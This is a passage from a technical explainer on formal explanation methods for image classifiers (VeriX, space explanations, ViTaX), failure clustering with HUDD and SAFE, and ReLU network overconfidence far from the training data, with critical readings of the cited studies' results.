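The drop of more than a third on the traffic signs comes entirely from the better order. About 200 of the pixels in the original explanations were included only because of the ranking. Even the shorter explanations fix about a third of an image's 1,024 pixels, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

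The averages leave out images for which no pixel had to stay fixed. These made up 4% of the images that an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified correctly. Adversarial training raised that share to 52.3% and reduced the average explanation for the remaining images from 177 pixels to 128. Wu and colleagues also use the size of an explanation as a warning sign of wrong decisions and unfamiliar inputs.

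### Describing a region with inequalities

VeriX describes a box around the input, in which some features are fixed and the others each vary within an interval. A box can't represent a trade-off between features, such as the one along the sloping part of the two-feature network's boundary, where a higher x1 is harmless as long as x2 is low enough.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) replaces the box with a logical formula. A space explanation of class A is any formula that guarantees class A for every input that satisfies it. Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, produces these formulas. It takes two contradictory statements, P and Q, and finds a third, called an interpolant, that follows from P, contradicts Q, and uses only the variables P and Q share.

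Suppose the network assigns class A to the input (0.5, 0.9). To explain this decision, let P be "x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.9", and let Q describe the network's calculation and state that the result is a class other than A. P and Q contradict each other because the network does assign A to this input. The solver proves the contradiction and builds an interpolant from the proof. The interpolant contains no variables for the neurons inside the network because P and Q share only the input features. Every input that satisfies the interpolant gets class A because the interpolant contradicts Q, and the original input is among them because the interpolant follows from P.

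One valid interpolant in this case is

x1 < 2 and x1 + 3·x2 < 5.

This interpolant covers the entire region of class A up to the decision boundary, and it includes the trade-off. But "x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1.2", which stops short of the boundary, is also a valid interpolant, as is P itself, which covers a single point. The definition guarantees the class inside the region, but how close the region comes to the boundary depends on the interpolation algorithm, much as a VeriX explanation depends on the order in which the method checks the features.

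Labbaf and colleagues tested five algorithms. One left every feature at its original value on all three datasets, so its explanations covered only the input itself. Others produced formulas describing regions in which every feature could vary. On a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical indicators, these regions reflected a relation between age and cholesterol. Computing them took 0.04 seconds and one solver call, compared with 0.53 seconds and about 40 calls for explanations built from intervals. Neither the formula-based regions nor the interval-based ones generally contained the other.

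Readability is a bigger problem here than speed. Most of the heart-attack formulas contained about 51 inequalities. For one algorithm, an exhaustive reduction cut this to 3.8 on average and raised the time to 17 seconds. A doctor could discuss four inequalities about age and cholesterol with a colleague. On MNIST, formulas typically had 209 inequalities over 784 pixels, which makes them useful mainly to another program. One algorithm produced more than 67,000 inequalities, and attempts to shorten the MNIST formulas ran out of time.

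### A stop sign and two wrong answers

VeriX fixes a pixel if freeing it could change the predicted class, however harmless the confusion. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that some confusions matter far more than others. In their example, a network correctly recognises a stop sign. The nearest alternative is "no passing", which they consider a low risk, while the boundary with the dangerous alternative, "60 kph", is further away. An untargeted explanation therefore mostly reflects what keeps the decision from becoming "no passing".

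In their method, ViTaX, the engineer names the dangerous class t. ViTaX looks for a set of features that can all move by up to ε without letting t catch up with the original class y. For a set M of movable features, it computes the range of each class score over all permitted movements and requires

lowest score of y > highest score of t.

Wang and colleagues call this targeted ε-robustness. It gives a semifactual explanation: even if these pixels change by up to ε, "60 kph" does not score higher than "stop".

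To choose the set, ViTaX computes the gradient of the score of t at the input and ranks the features by its absolute value, largest first. It then looks for the longest run of features from the top of the ranking that meets the condition. A binary search can find this run because freeing more features can only widen the ranges. In an illustration with 16 features, the first eight fail, the first four pass, the first six fail and the first five pass, so the answer is the first five. For 784 pixels, the search takes about ten calls to the solver, compared with 784 for VeriX.

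VeriX and ViTaX produce similar-looking pictures, but VeriX highlights the features that it holds fixed, while ViTaX highlights the features that are allowed to change. A larger VeriX explanation therefore means that more of the image has to stay the same, while a larger ViTaX explanation means that the network tolerates changes in more of it. An engineer would be wrong to read the highlighted pixels in a ViTaX picture as the ones that guarantee the decision.

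The ViTaX condition is also narrower than Wang and colleagues' phrase "the decision persists" suggests. It compares only y with t, so the permitted changes may still turn the stop sign into "no passing". Wang and colleagues list this among their limitations and give the example of a handwritten 7 that was safe from being misclassified as a 9 but not as an 8.

Their published algorithm includes an optional second condition, that t stays ahead of all the remaining classes, but their experiments leave it out. For the stop sign, this condition would make the binary search unreliable. With few movable pixels, "no passing" is still ahead of "60 kph", so the condition fails. It may hold for a larger set, but the binary search tries smaller sets after a failure.

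A targeted version of VeriX would be easy to build. VeriX+ already checks rival classes one at a time, so an engineer could have it check only "60 kph". The result would be a set of pixels that, as long as they stay fixed, prevent the network from predicting "60 kph". This set would usually be smaller than the untargeted one.

### The gradient again

Ranking by gradient reintroduces a problem that saliency maps have. At (0.5, 0.9), with B as the target and ε = 0.7, the gradient of B's score is (1, 0) because the neuron is off, so ViTaX ranks x1 first. If x1 alone moves, B's score reaches at most 1.2 and A's stays at 2, so the condition holds. If both inputs move, B's score can reach 3.0 and the condition fails, so ViTaX returns x1.

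The guarantee is true, since x1 can move by 0.7 without changing the decision. But Wang and colleagues present the returned set as the features most sensitive to the transition from y to t. That description is wrong here, because moving x2 by the same amount crosses the boundary. If the ranking had correctly put x2 first, ViTaX would have returned the empty set, because the first feature already fails. An engineer would see x1 highlighted in the first case and nothing in the second, so neither explanation would show x2.

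Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of an explanation depends on the ranking. Their proof guarantees that the returned features can move safely, but it does not guarantee that the ranking found the features that would push the decision across the boundary.

### ViTaX and VeriX on digits and traffic signs

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 correctly classified test images per dataset.

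| Measure | MNIST: VeriX | MNIST: ViTaX | GTSRB: VeriX | GTSRB: ViTaX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Features in the explanation | 472.3 | 121.5 | 765.0 | 30.6 |
| Time in seconds | 700 | 12 | 1,536 | 47 |

Fidelity is how far the score of t rises, as a share of the original score of y, when the features in the explanation change by up to ε in the worst way, minus a penalty if other classes end up above t. ViTaX picks features by the gradient of t's score, which gives it an advantage over VeriX, which does not use t. High fidelity means that changing the chosen pixels pushes the network towards "60 kph", which is some evidence that the ranking usually works better on images than in the two-feature example. The verifier contributes little to fidelity. A search without any guarantee reached 0.52 on MNIST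 in a hundredth of a second, although only 0.10 on GTSRB.

The robustness test does the reverse. It holds the explanation fixed, replaces the rest of the image with parts of images from class t, and counts how often the decision does not become t. VeriX is designed for holding the explanation fixed, so its higher scores are unsurprising. ViTaX's guarantee doesn't cover this situation. With only 31 features of a traffic sign held fixed, the decision became t in 30% of the trials, which gives a score of 0.70. Even that score may overstate the explanation's robustness, because a trial also counts as a success if the decision changes to some third class.

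The size comparison is the least meaningful. Wang and colleagues treat a smaller set as better for both methods, but a VeriX set contains the features that must stay fixed, while a ViTaX set contains features that can move. Thirty-one movable features are therefore a weaker guarantee than 300 would be. An engineer can infer from a small ViTaX set that the ranking put sensitive features first, so the network's tolerance soon ran out. VeriX did produce a poor explanation for the traffic signs. Its set has 765 features and the image has 784 pixels, so if the count is in pixels, almost the whole sign must stay fixed. The wide perturbation range probably contributed, since the ViTaX experiments on GTSRB used an ε of about 10%, twenty times the value in the original VeriX experiments.

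ViTaX was 59 times as fast as the original VeriX on MNIST and 33 times as fast on GTSRB. Much of this speedup comes from solving an easier problem, with only one rival class and one run of features. Wang and colleagues did not compare ViTaX with VeriX+, which had cut the time for a convolutional traffic-sign network by a factor of more than seven.

### Which solver gave the guarantee

Each of these guarantees depends on the solver that checks it. A solver is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Complete solvers can be very slow on ReLU networks, so engineers often use a sound but incomplete one, which sometimes ends without an answer.

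VeriX fixes a feature whenever the solver fails to decide a check. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation contains features that could have been left free. On MNIST, the explanation grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels when Wu and colleagues replaced the complete solver with DeepPoly. Even the complete solver had a limit of 300 seconds per check, so some of its explanations may not be minimal either.

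When ViTaX cannot prove that a set of features is safe, it treats the set as unsafe and returns a smaller one. On a small MNIST network, an exact solver allowed an average of 129.7 features to vary and took 31 seconds, while a sound approximation, Approximate Star, allowed 111.5 and took 2 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximation may have isolated a more critical set. A simpler explanation is that it failed to prove the safety of about 18 safe features, which is another reason not to assume that a small set is a good one.

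The soundness theorem for ViTaX assumes a solver that is sound and complete. With Approximate Star, its main claim still holds, because the returned features can change safely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the run of features is the longest that would pass. Wang and colleagues don't state whether the comparison with VeriX used Approximate Star or a third solver, CP-Star. The 12-second time on MNIST suggests Approximate Star, since CP-Star took about 55 seconds on a similar network.

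CP-Star does not seem to be sound in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues cite a paper on *probabilistic* robustness analysis as its source and omit CP-Star from the list of sound methods in their appendix. In their results for the small network, it let 130.3 features move on average, slightly more than the exact solver. A sound solver can never certify a longer run than an exact one, so if both processed the same images, CP-Star must have certified at least one unsafe set.

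This affects the claims about large networks, because all the results on them come from CP-Star. Those results are therefore probable rather than proved, although the paper describes ViTaX guarantees in general as deterministic. The largest network in the ViTaX experiments, an MNIST digit classifier, has 693,802 parameters. Each explanation for it took about a minute, averaged over ten images.

Explanations with firmer guarantees have been computed for smaller networks. The fully connected MNIST network in the VeriX+ experiments has two hidden layers of ten neurons, or about 8,000 parameters, and misclassifies 6% of the test digits. The convolutional traffic-sign network reached 90% accuracy on only the ten most frequent of 43 sign types. Labbaf and colleagues worked with an MNIST network that has one hidden layer of 200 neurons and about 159,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million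 in ResNet50.

### Changes that a pixel range leaves out

A range of ε per pixel is convenient for a solver, but weather and traffic don't change images that way. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and fog mixes every pixel with a light grey of 0.8. If the fog makes up 10% of the mixture, a black tyre rises from 0 to 0.08, which is outside a range of 5%. A mist that a driver would barely notice can therefore fall outside the guarantee. A one-pixel shift of the camera can too, because a pixel at the edge of a white line may change from black to white.

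Fog also changes the pixels that VeriX holds fixed. Wu and colleagues overlook this when they apply VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a wing camera. Using ε = 5%, they suggest that modest changes in brightness from the weather will not compromise taxiing. But such a change brightens the whole picture, including the centreline pixels in the explanation, and the guarantee holds only if those pixels stay unchanged. It covers a change to the whole image only when the explanation is empty, as it was for half of the correctly classified digits in the adversarially trained network.

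Occlusion is somewhat easier to handle. A sticker or a splash of mud can change a few pixels by any amount, so the engineer can set ε to 100% and see which pixels remain free. An occlusion that stays within the free pixels can't alter the decision. If it touches a fixed pixel, the guarantee no longer applies, and there may be few free pixels when ε is 100%.

A new object can cause trouble even when the guarantee applies. If a pedestrian steps into a part of the scene where every pixel may take any value, a network whose output was to drive on will provably keep that output. VeriX proves that a decision stays the same and explains it in the same way whether or not it is correct, so the engineer needs the specification to identify wrong decisions.

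## Grouping failures by their explanations

On a labelled test set, the engineer already knows which decisions are wrong, but there can be too many to study one by one. The gaze network with the threshold at 67.5 degrees classified 95.95% of its 132,630 test images correctly, which leaves 5,371 failures. An engineer who looks at the heatmaps for a small random sample of these may miss a cause behind only a few dozen failures.

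Fahmy and colleagues built a tool called HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) to group failures that share a cause. They worked with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors that was developing the gaze network. HUDD computes heatmaps for every failure and groups failures with similar heatmaps. The engineer then looks at a few images from each group.

### Passing relevance back through the network

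HUDD's heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. While a saliency map measures how fast a score changes, LRP divides the score up. It starts with the score of the chosen class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, among the neurons that contributed to it. In an ordinary layer, neuron i receives the relevance

R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_j z_jk) · R_k, where z_ik = a_i · w⁺_ik.

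Here k runs over the neurons of the next layer, whose relevance LRP has already computed, and j runs over the neurons in i's layer. The output of neuron i is a_i, and w⁺_ik is the weight of its connection to k, with negative weights counted as zero. The fraction is neuron i's share of the positive input to k. These shares add up to one, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

The two-feature network wrongly assigns B to the input (1.5, 1.3), where B scores 2.4. Feature x1 contributes 1.5 of this directly, and the ReLU neuron contributes the other 0.9, which is its output of 0.3 times its weight of 3. The neuron's only input is x2, so the whole 0.9 is attributed to x2, and the heatmap is (1.5, 0.9).

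x1 has the larger number, although x2 caused the error. Without the neuron's 0.9, B would have scored 1.5 and lost to A, which always scores 2. LRP explains the winning score rather than its margin over the other score, so someone who read only this heatmap would probably blame the wrong feature. This problem affects HUDD less because HUDD only needs failures with the same cause to have similar heatmaps.

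LRP also gives a score to every neuron in every inner layer, whereas methods that treat the network as a black box can only score the input pixels. Fahmy and colleagues cluster on inner layers because these abstract away details such as the image background.

### From heatmaps to clusters

For each layer, HUDD rescales the heatmaps using the smallest and largest values found in that layer. It then measures the distance between two failures a and b by comparing their heatmaps H neuron by neuron:

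d(a, b) = √( Σ_i (H_i(a) − H_i(b))² ).

HUDD builds the clusters from the bottom up. Every failure starts as its own cluster, and at each step HUDD merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters K, it computes

W = (1/K) · Σ_j D_j · n_j / n.

D_j is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j, n_j is the number of images in that cluster, and n is the number of failures. W falls as the number of clusters, K, grows, and HUDD picks the K at the bend in the curve, beyond which adding clusters hardly lowers W. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest W.

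This way of choosing a layer is questionable. The weights n_j/n already add up to one, so also dividing by K favours layers with many clusters. The distance also tends to grow with heatmap size. In AlexNet, the design used for the gaze network, the heatmap of the eighth layer has 43,264 entries and that of the tenth has 4,096. If the typical difference per entry were the same in both, distances in the eighth layer would be about 3.2 times as large. HUDD may therefore select a small layer, or one with many clusters, instead of the layer with the most coherent clusters.

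Clustering can also separate failures that have the same cause, so an engineer who finds two clusters should not assume that there are two faults. The two-feature network fails on (1.5, 1.3), (1.9, 1.1) and (0.2, 1.8), each time because the neuron adds too much to B's score. Their heatmaps are (1.5, 0.9), (1.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 2.4). The first two heatmaps are 0.72 apart, but the third is 1.98 from the first and 2.70 from the second, so it could easily end up in a separate cluster.

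### What the gaze clusters contained

The gaze network's labelling rule divides the circle into eight directions, with boundaries every 45 degrees from 22.5 to 337.5. The UnityEyes simulator generated the images, so the exact angle of every eye is known. Fahmy and colleagues describe five of the clusters that HUDD found, which need quite different repairs.

| What the images share | What is inconsistent | Remedy |
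| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze angle close to a threshold (two clusters) | The network's decisions depart from the specified threshold | Retrain with more images near the threshold |
| Eye looking at the middle centre | The specification has no class for it | Add a class |
| Closed eye, so the pupil is barely visible | The specification has no class for it | Add a class |
| Unlikely face position, with the pupil barely visible | The simulator produces images that drivers are unlikely to produce | Improve the simulator |

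HUDD's clusters differ from the groups that sorting the failures by their wrong label would produce. The network mislabelled some eyes looking at the middle as "top centre" and others as "top left", but HUDD put them in one cluster. The network also mislabelled some eyes near the "top right" threshold as "top centre", and HUDD kept those separate from the middle-looking eyes with the same wrong label.

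The threshold clusters reflect where most of the network's failures occur. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) counts the gaze failures within 11.25 degrees of each threshold, which is a quarter of a class. The counts range from 386 at 67.5 degrees to 726 at 337.5 degrees and total 4,766, or 89% of all failures. The simulator draws gaze angles uniformly and these zones cover half the circle, so the network is wrong on about 7.2% of eyes inside the zones and 0.9% outside.

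Failures may cluster near a threshold because the network learned the boundary in the wrong place or because it cannot judge the angle precisely enough. With simulated images, the engineer can distinguish the two by sorting the cluster's images by angle. If the network called eyes at 113 to 116 degrees "top centre" but made no errors just below 112.5, the boundary would have shifted. Errors on both sides would suggest that the network is imprecise. More training images might help in both cases, but only a shifted boundary could be corrected by moving it back.

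The missing class is the most valuable finding because retraining alone cannot repair it. HUDD would select more images of eyes looking at the middle, the simulator would label each with one of the eight directions, and the network would train on wrong labels. Fahmy and colleagues write that inspecting the clusters has no bearing on the later retraining, which is true of how HUDD runs but is bad advice for this cluster.

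### Checking the clusters against the simulator

Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four were for systems under development at IEE and used simulated images. The other two used real photographs, one to detect eyeglasses and the other to recognise traffic signs. The last column of the table assumes that an engineer looks at five images per cluster.

| Network | Test accuracy | Failures | Clusters | Failures inspected |
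| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 1.49% |
| Eye closure | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 13.82% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 5.38% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 1,554 | 71 | 22.84% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.11% | 838 | 14 | 8.35% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 4.31% |

The saving is real only if the images in a cluster share a cause that a person can recognise. Fahmy and colleagues did not test this with people. They used the simulator's parameters, such as gaze angle, eyelid opening and head position, and listed in advance the values at which they expected trouble. These included the class thresholds and the most extreme head positions. A cluster counted as explained if it met two conditions:

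- At least one of the listed parameters varied less than half as much (in variance) within the cluster as among all failures.
- The cluster's average for that parameter was close to a troublesome value.

By this test, HUDD explained 86.66% of the gaze clusters (13 of 15), 57.14% of the eye-closure clusters (8 of 14) and 88.24% of the head-pose clusters (15 of 17). The paper left out the landmark network because no comparable list of values existed for it. The table above lists 16 gaze clusters, not 15, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the sixteenth cluster failed the test, the share of gaze clusters explained would be 81%.

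The gaze figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because "close" again means within a quarter of a class width of a boundary, and a cluster with a random average angle would meet that condition half the time. The first condition is stricter because it requires the images to have similar angles. But a tight cluster of eyes at 78 degrees would meet both conditions, even though 78 degrees is more than 10 degrees inside "top centre".

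The clusters that failed the test are more encouraging. In the two unexplained head-pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which none of the training images had. Fahmy and colleagues think the teeth may have confused the network because they stand out in a grey image. Under this test, the clusters count as failures because teeth were not on the engineers' list of expected causes, but a method that finds an unexpected cause is more useful than one that confirms the list. The explanation is still a guess, and editing the teeth out of the images and running the network again would test it.

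### Retraining on the clusters

HUDD also uses the clusters to choose new training images. Engineers collect a large set of unlabelled images, and HUDD picks those whose heatmaps are closest to a known failure. Each cluster gets a quota in proportion to its size. People then label only the selected images, which were 1,615 out of 72,500 for the gaze network. Before retraining, HUDD duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are equally large, so that a rare cause gets as much weight as a common one.

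For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of randomly chosen images. They retrained the network on only the images it got wrong for one baseline, and on all of them for the other. The table gives the average accuracy over ten repetitions.

| Network | Before | Better baseline | HUDD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Eye closure | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
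| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |

Most of the paper's reported improvement of up to 30.24 points comes from having more data. Random selection raised the landmark network's accuracy by 28.84 points. HUDD's selection adds between 0.3 and 2.1 points. HUDD removed about 370 of the gaze network's 5,371 failures, while both baselines made that network slightly worse.

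Even the small advantage may be overstated, because HUDD selects images that resemble failures in the test set, and Fahmy and colleagues then measure accuracy on that same test set. The baselines do not use the test failures. A fair comparison needs a test set that was not used in the selection. It should also report the failures for each cause separately, because fixing a rare but dangerous failure hardly changes overall accuracy.

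### Clustering without heatmaps

HUDD requires access to the network's internals and an implementation of the right LRP formula for each type of layer. Companies that buy a finished network often cannot meet these requirements. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore removes the heatmaps. Its tool, SAFE, has the same name as the unrelated counterfactual method for driving scenes.

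SAFE passes each failing image through VGG16, a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and extracts 512 numbers that summarise its content. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses these to 256 while keeping as much of their variation as possible. The DBSCAN algorithm then finds dense groups of images. An image is a core point if it has a minimum number of others within a given distance. DBSCAN links core points within that distance of each other into a cluster, adds the images around them, and discards the rest as noise. It can find clusters of any shape, whereas Ward's method, which HUDD uses, favours compact, round ones.

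SAFE uses only one thing from the failing network, the list of images that it got wrong. It groups these images by how similar they are according to a different network, so its clusters do not explain the failing network's decisions. Evidence from Attaoui and colleagues suggests that they are nevertheless at least as useful as clusters based on such explanations.

| Measure | Gaze: HUDD / SAFE | Eye closure: HUDD / SAFE | Head pose: HUDD / SAFE |
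| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clusters with a plausible cause | 86% / 86% | 57% / 100% | 88% / 90% |
| Troublesome values found | 71% / 92% | 50% / 64% | 60% / 80% |

SAFE's figures are medians over ten trainings of each network. HUDD was too slow to repeat, so its figures come from one training of each. For the gaze network, computing HUDD's heatmaps took 3,920 seconds and about 79 gigabytes of memory, while computing SAFE's features took 176 seconds and 74 megabytes. Retraining on SAFE's selection gave accuracy 0.1 to 3.9 points higher than retraining on HUDD's.

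In one gaze run, HUDD found clusters for all eight angle thresholds, as SAFE did, but it missed a head turned fully to one side, a head tilted to either vertical extreme, and a pupil hidden by the eyelid. Heatmaps were thus sufficient for the failures at decision boundaries but missed several rarer conditions. This is only one run on one network, but it matters to an engineer who relies on clusters to reveal corner cases.

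SAFE has its own difficulty with rare failures. In one head-pose run, it required at least nine images for a core point, so a cause with fewer examples would usually end up as noise or in a cluster with a different cause. Its clusters can also be too coarse. It divided the roughly 800 failures of the eyeglasses network into only two clusters, and although ten images are quick to inspect, they can hardly represent every reason for those failures.

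Attaoui and colleagues also tested the assumption that five images are enough. They showed 19 doctoral students random images from SAFE's clusters and asked what the images had in common. With five images, 89% answered correctly, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen. The decline was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that more images helped. However, the students chose their answers from a list of descriptions, which is much easier than noticing something unexpected without one, as an engineer looking at the faces with white teeth would have to do.

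### Whether the heatmaps do the work

SAFE differs from HUDD in both its features and its clustering algorithm, so comparing the two methods cannot show which change caused the difference in results. The later study by Attaoui and colleagues separates the effects of these changes by testing 99 combinations. They took features from four ImageNet networks (each with and without further training on the task), an autoencoder, input heatmaps and HUDD's inner-layer heatmaps. They combined each with three clustering algorithms and with PCA, UMAP or no compression. UMAP places the images on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, which separates groups.

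To know the true cause of each failure, they took images that the networks had classified correctly and damaged them until the networks failed. They added blur, noise, darkness or a black border, drew masks and sunglasses on faces, and placed objects such as a washing machine on car seats. They then measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have its most common cause, and coverage, the share of causes that have at least one cluster devoted to them. For the damaged images, a cluster counts as devoted to a cause if at least 90% of its images have that cause.

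The next table compares five of the combinations, all using DBSCAN, on the gaze, eye-closure and head-pose networks. Each cell gives average purity, then average coverage, in percent.

| Features and compression | Damage, equally common | Damage, unequally common | Original failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HUDD heatmaps, PCA | 55 / 25 | 57 / 32 | 85 / 86 |
| HUDD heatmaps, UMAP | 99 / 96 | 85 / 68 | 92 / 91 |
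| Input heatmaps, UMAP | 99 / 92 | 84 / 64 | 86 / 70 |
| VGG16 features, none | 78 / 58 | 76 / 56 | 87 / 62 |
| VGG16 features, UMAP | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 87 / 100 |

When all the causes were equally common, the choice of compression method mattered far more than the choice of features. Replacing PCA with UMAP raised the purity of the heatmap clusters from 55% to 99%, and then replacing the heatmaps with VGG16 features added only one percentage point. VGG16 features without compression did worse than heatmaps with UMAP. Part of SAFE's original advantage over HUDD may therefore have come from its clustering algorithm rather than from dropping the heatmaps. The study cannot confirm this directly, because Attaoui and colleagues discarded HUDD's own clustering algorithm after a preliminary test on the head-pose network.

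Heatmaps did much worse when some causes were rare. They also seem to have done badly on the three networks missing from the table, which detect children left in cars, predict steering angles and locate other cars. Across all six networks, no combination with heatmaps averaged more than about 70% purity, so one that reached 99% on three of them can have averaged at most about 41% on the others. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps work poorly when damage affects the whole image. If two images are equally blurred but one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, the network may respond to different parts of each, and their heatmaps will then differ even though blur caused both failures.

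On the networks' original failures, inner-layer heatmaps gave the purest clusters of all 99 combinations, at 92%, but VGG16 features with UMAP found every listed cause. Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG16 with UMAP because missing a cause is worse in a safety analysis than having a few stray images in a cluster. That priority is sensible, but coverage is easier to achieve in this part of the study because a cluster only needs its most common cause to match and doesn't have to meet the 90% requirement.

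Heatmaps are therefore not needed to find these causes. But the benchmark favours grouping by appearance, since blur, a mask or a turned head are all visible in the picture. A heatmap should be most useful when similar images fail for different reasons, or when dissimilar images fail because the network relies on the same irrelevant detail. None of the 99 combinations was tested on a known fault of that kind. One could train a network to rely on an irrelevant detail, as Zemni and colleagues did for their user study, and see which features group the resulting failures together.

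The recommended combination covered every cause of more than 18% of a network's failures but only 85% of the less common causes, and no combination did well on causes below 5%. The recommended one produced 174 clusters for 28 of the 29 pairs of network and damage, or about six clusters per pair. Attaoui and colleagues calculate a saving of 91%, but this assumes that inspecting a cluster takes no more work than inspecting one image. The saving would be smaller if the engineer inspected five images per cluster, which could mean looking at as many as 870 images.

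A cluster's size is a poor guide to its importance. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of bags in child seats, which may be very common but cause only false alarms. Misjudging a driver's gaze can prevent the system from detecting that the driver is not watching the road, so a small cluster of these failures may deserve attention first.

### From clusters to rules

A person still has to look at each cluster and describe its cause. Attaoui and colleagues mention another tool from their group, SEDE, which partly automates this by deriving expressions for what the failing images have in common. An expression such as "gaze angle between 105 and 120 degrees" would be easier to use than a folder of images, because an engineer can check it against the specification and generate new images that satisfy it.

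Rules can also describe the state of the network. Fahmy and colleagues discuss earlier work that uses decision trees to find patterns of neuron activity common to one output class. In the two-feature network, one such rule is that the decision is correct if the ReLU neuron is off. The rule holds for every input because the boundary in the cell where the neuron is off is the line x1 = 2, as the requirements specify. All the errors therefore occur with the neuron on, so an engineer could use the rule as a monitor that flags those decisions, although many of them are correct.

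Fahmy and colleagues object that such trees cannot discover the causes of failures, because training a tree requires each example to be labelled with its group in advance. But clustering provides those labels, so an engineer could first cluster the failures and then train a tree to recognise each cluster from the neurons' activity. The tree could then be used to warn of similar failures on new inputs.

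Another way to find failures is to fit a simple surrogate, such as a small decision tree, to the network's decisions and search for inputs on which the two disagree. Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 4 and x2 from 0 to 2, with all combinations equally likely. The single split that best reproduces the two-feature network's decisions is "A if x1 is below 2, otherwise B". This is also the requirement, so an engineer who took the surrogate as an explanation of the network would conclude that the network had no faults. But the network disagrees with the surrogate on one sixth of the inputs, and it is wrong in each of those cases.

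A disagreement may just as well be the surrogate's mistake, so someone has to check it against the specification. The search also needs inputs that a simple model can handle, since a tree can split on gaze angle and head position but not sensibly on individual pixels. Attaoui and colleagues describe a related method that searches through simulator settings and uses decision trees to learn which regions are less safe and should be tested more. They point out that it can explain failures only on simulated inputs. SAFE and HUDD can group failures on real photographs, but only after the failures have occurred.

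## Explanations of rare inputs

A rare input encountered in use has no label to show whether the decision is wrong, and the network's scores may not indicate a problem. In the two-feature network, the input (−10, 0.9) has a margin of 12 even if x1 only ranged from 0 to 4 in training. The input's cell has no lower bound on x1, and F = 2 − x1 throughout the cell, so the margin is 1,002 at x1 = −1,000.

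Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability e^(f_k) / Σ_r e^(f_r). The highest probability is the network's confidence. With two classes and a margin m, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), or 82% for the ordinary input (0.5, 0.9) and 99.999% for the rare one. A monitor that flags low confidence would flag the ordinary input before the rare one.

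### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that nearly all ReLU networks behave this way. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. For almost every x there is a class k with

lim (α → ∞) e^(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(αx)) = 1.

In the proof, the inputs αx form a straight ray as α grows. The ray can't return to a cell it has left, because cells are convex, and there are finitely many cells, so it eventually stays in one. In that cell every score is linear in α, so the fastest-growing score exceeds the others by a margin that grows in proportion to α, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

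The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or similar piecewise linear neurons. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a cell, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The result holds for almost every x, with exceptions such as x = (0, −1) in the two-feature network, where the margin is 2 and the confidence 88% for every α. If that ray is tilted slightly to either side, the confidence approaches 100% as α grows.

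A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant, called the temperature. The gap between the scores still grows with α, so the network still becomes overconfident, but at larger values of α.

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid brightness range, confidence stayed above 95% for at least 98.7% of them.

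They then tried to reduce the overconfidence with a training method called ACET. It fills half of each training batch with noise images, alters these to raise the network's confidence, and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. The table compares ordinary training with ACET for a CIFAR-10 network. FPR95 is the error rate on either familiar or unfamiliar images when the threshold is set to recognise 95% of the other group.

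| Test images | Mean confidence: ordinary / ACET | FPR95: ordinary / ACET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.95 / 0.95 | – |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 / 0.11 | 100% / 0.8% |
| House numbers | 0.80 / 0.26 | 78.3% / 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other classes | 0.76 / 0.76 | 71.5% / 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 / 0.75 | 66.7% / 67.7% |

ACET lowered confidence on noise and house numbers but not on photographs that resemble the training images. An image of a traffic corner case shows mostly ordinary road, so ACET probably would not help there either. The theorem still holds after ACET, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45 brought the network back to 99.9% confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training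 examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

### From pixel faults to unusual sequences

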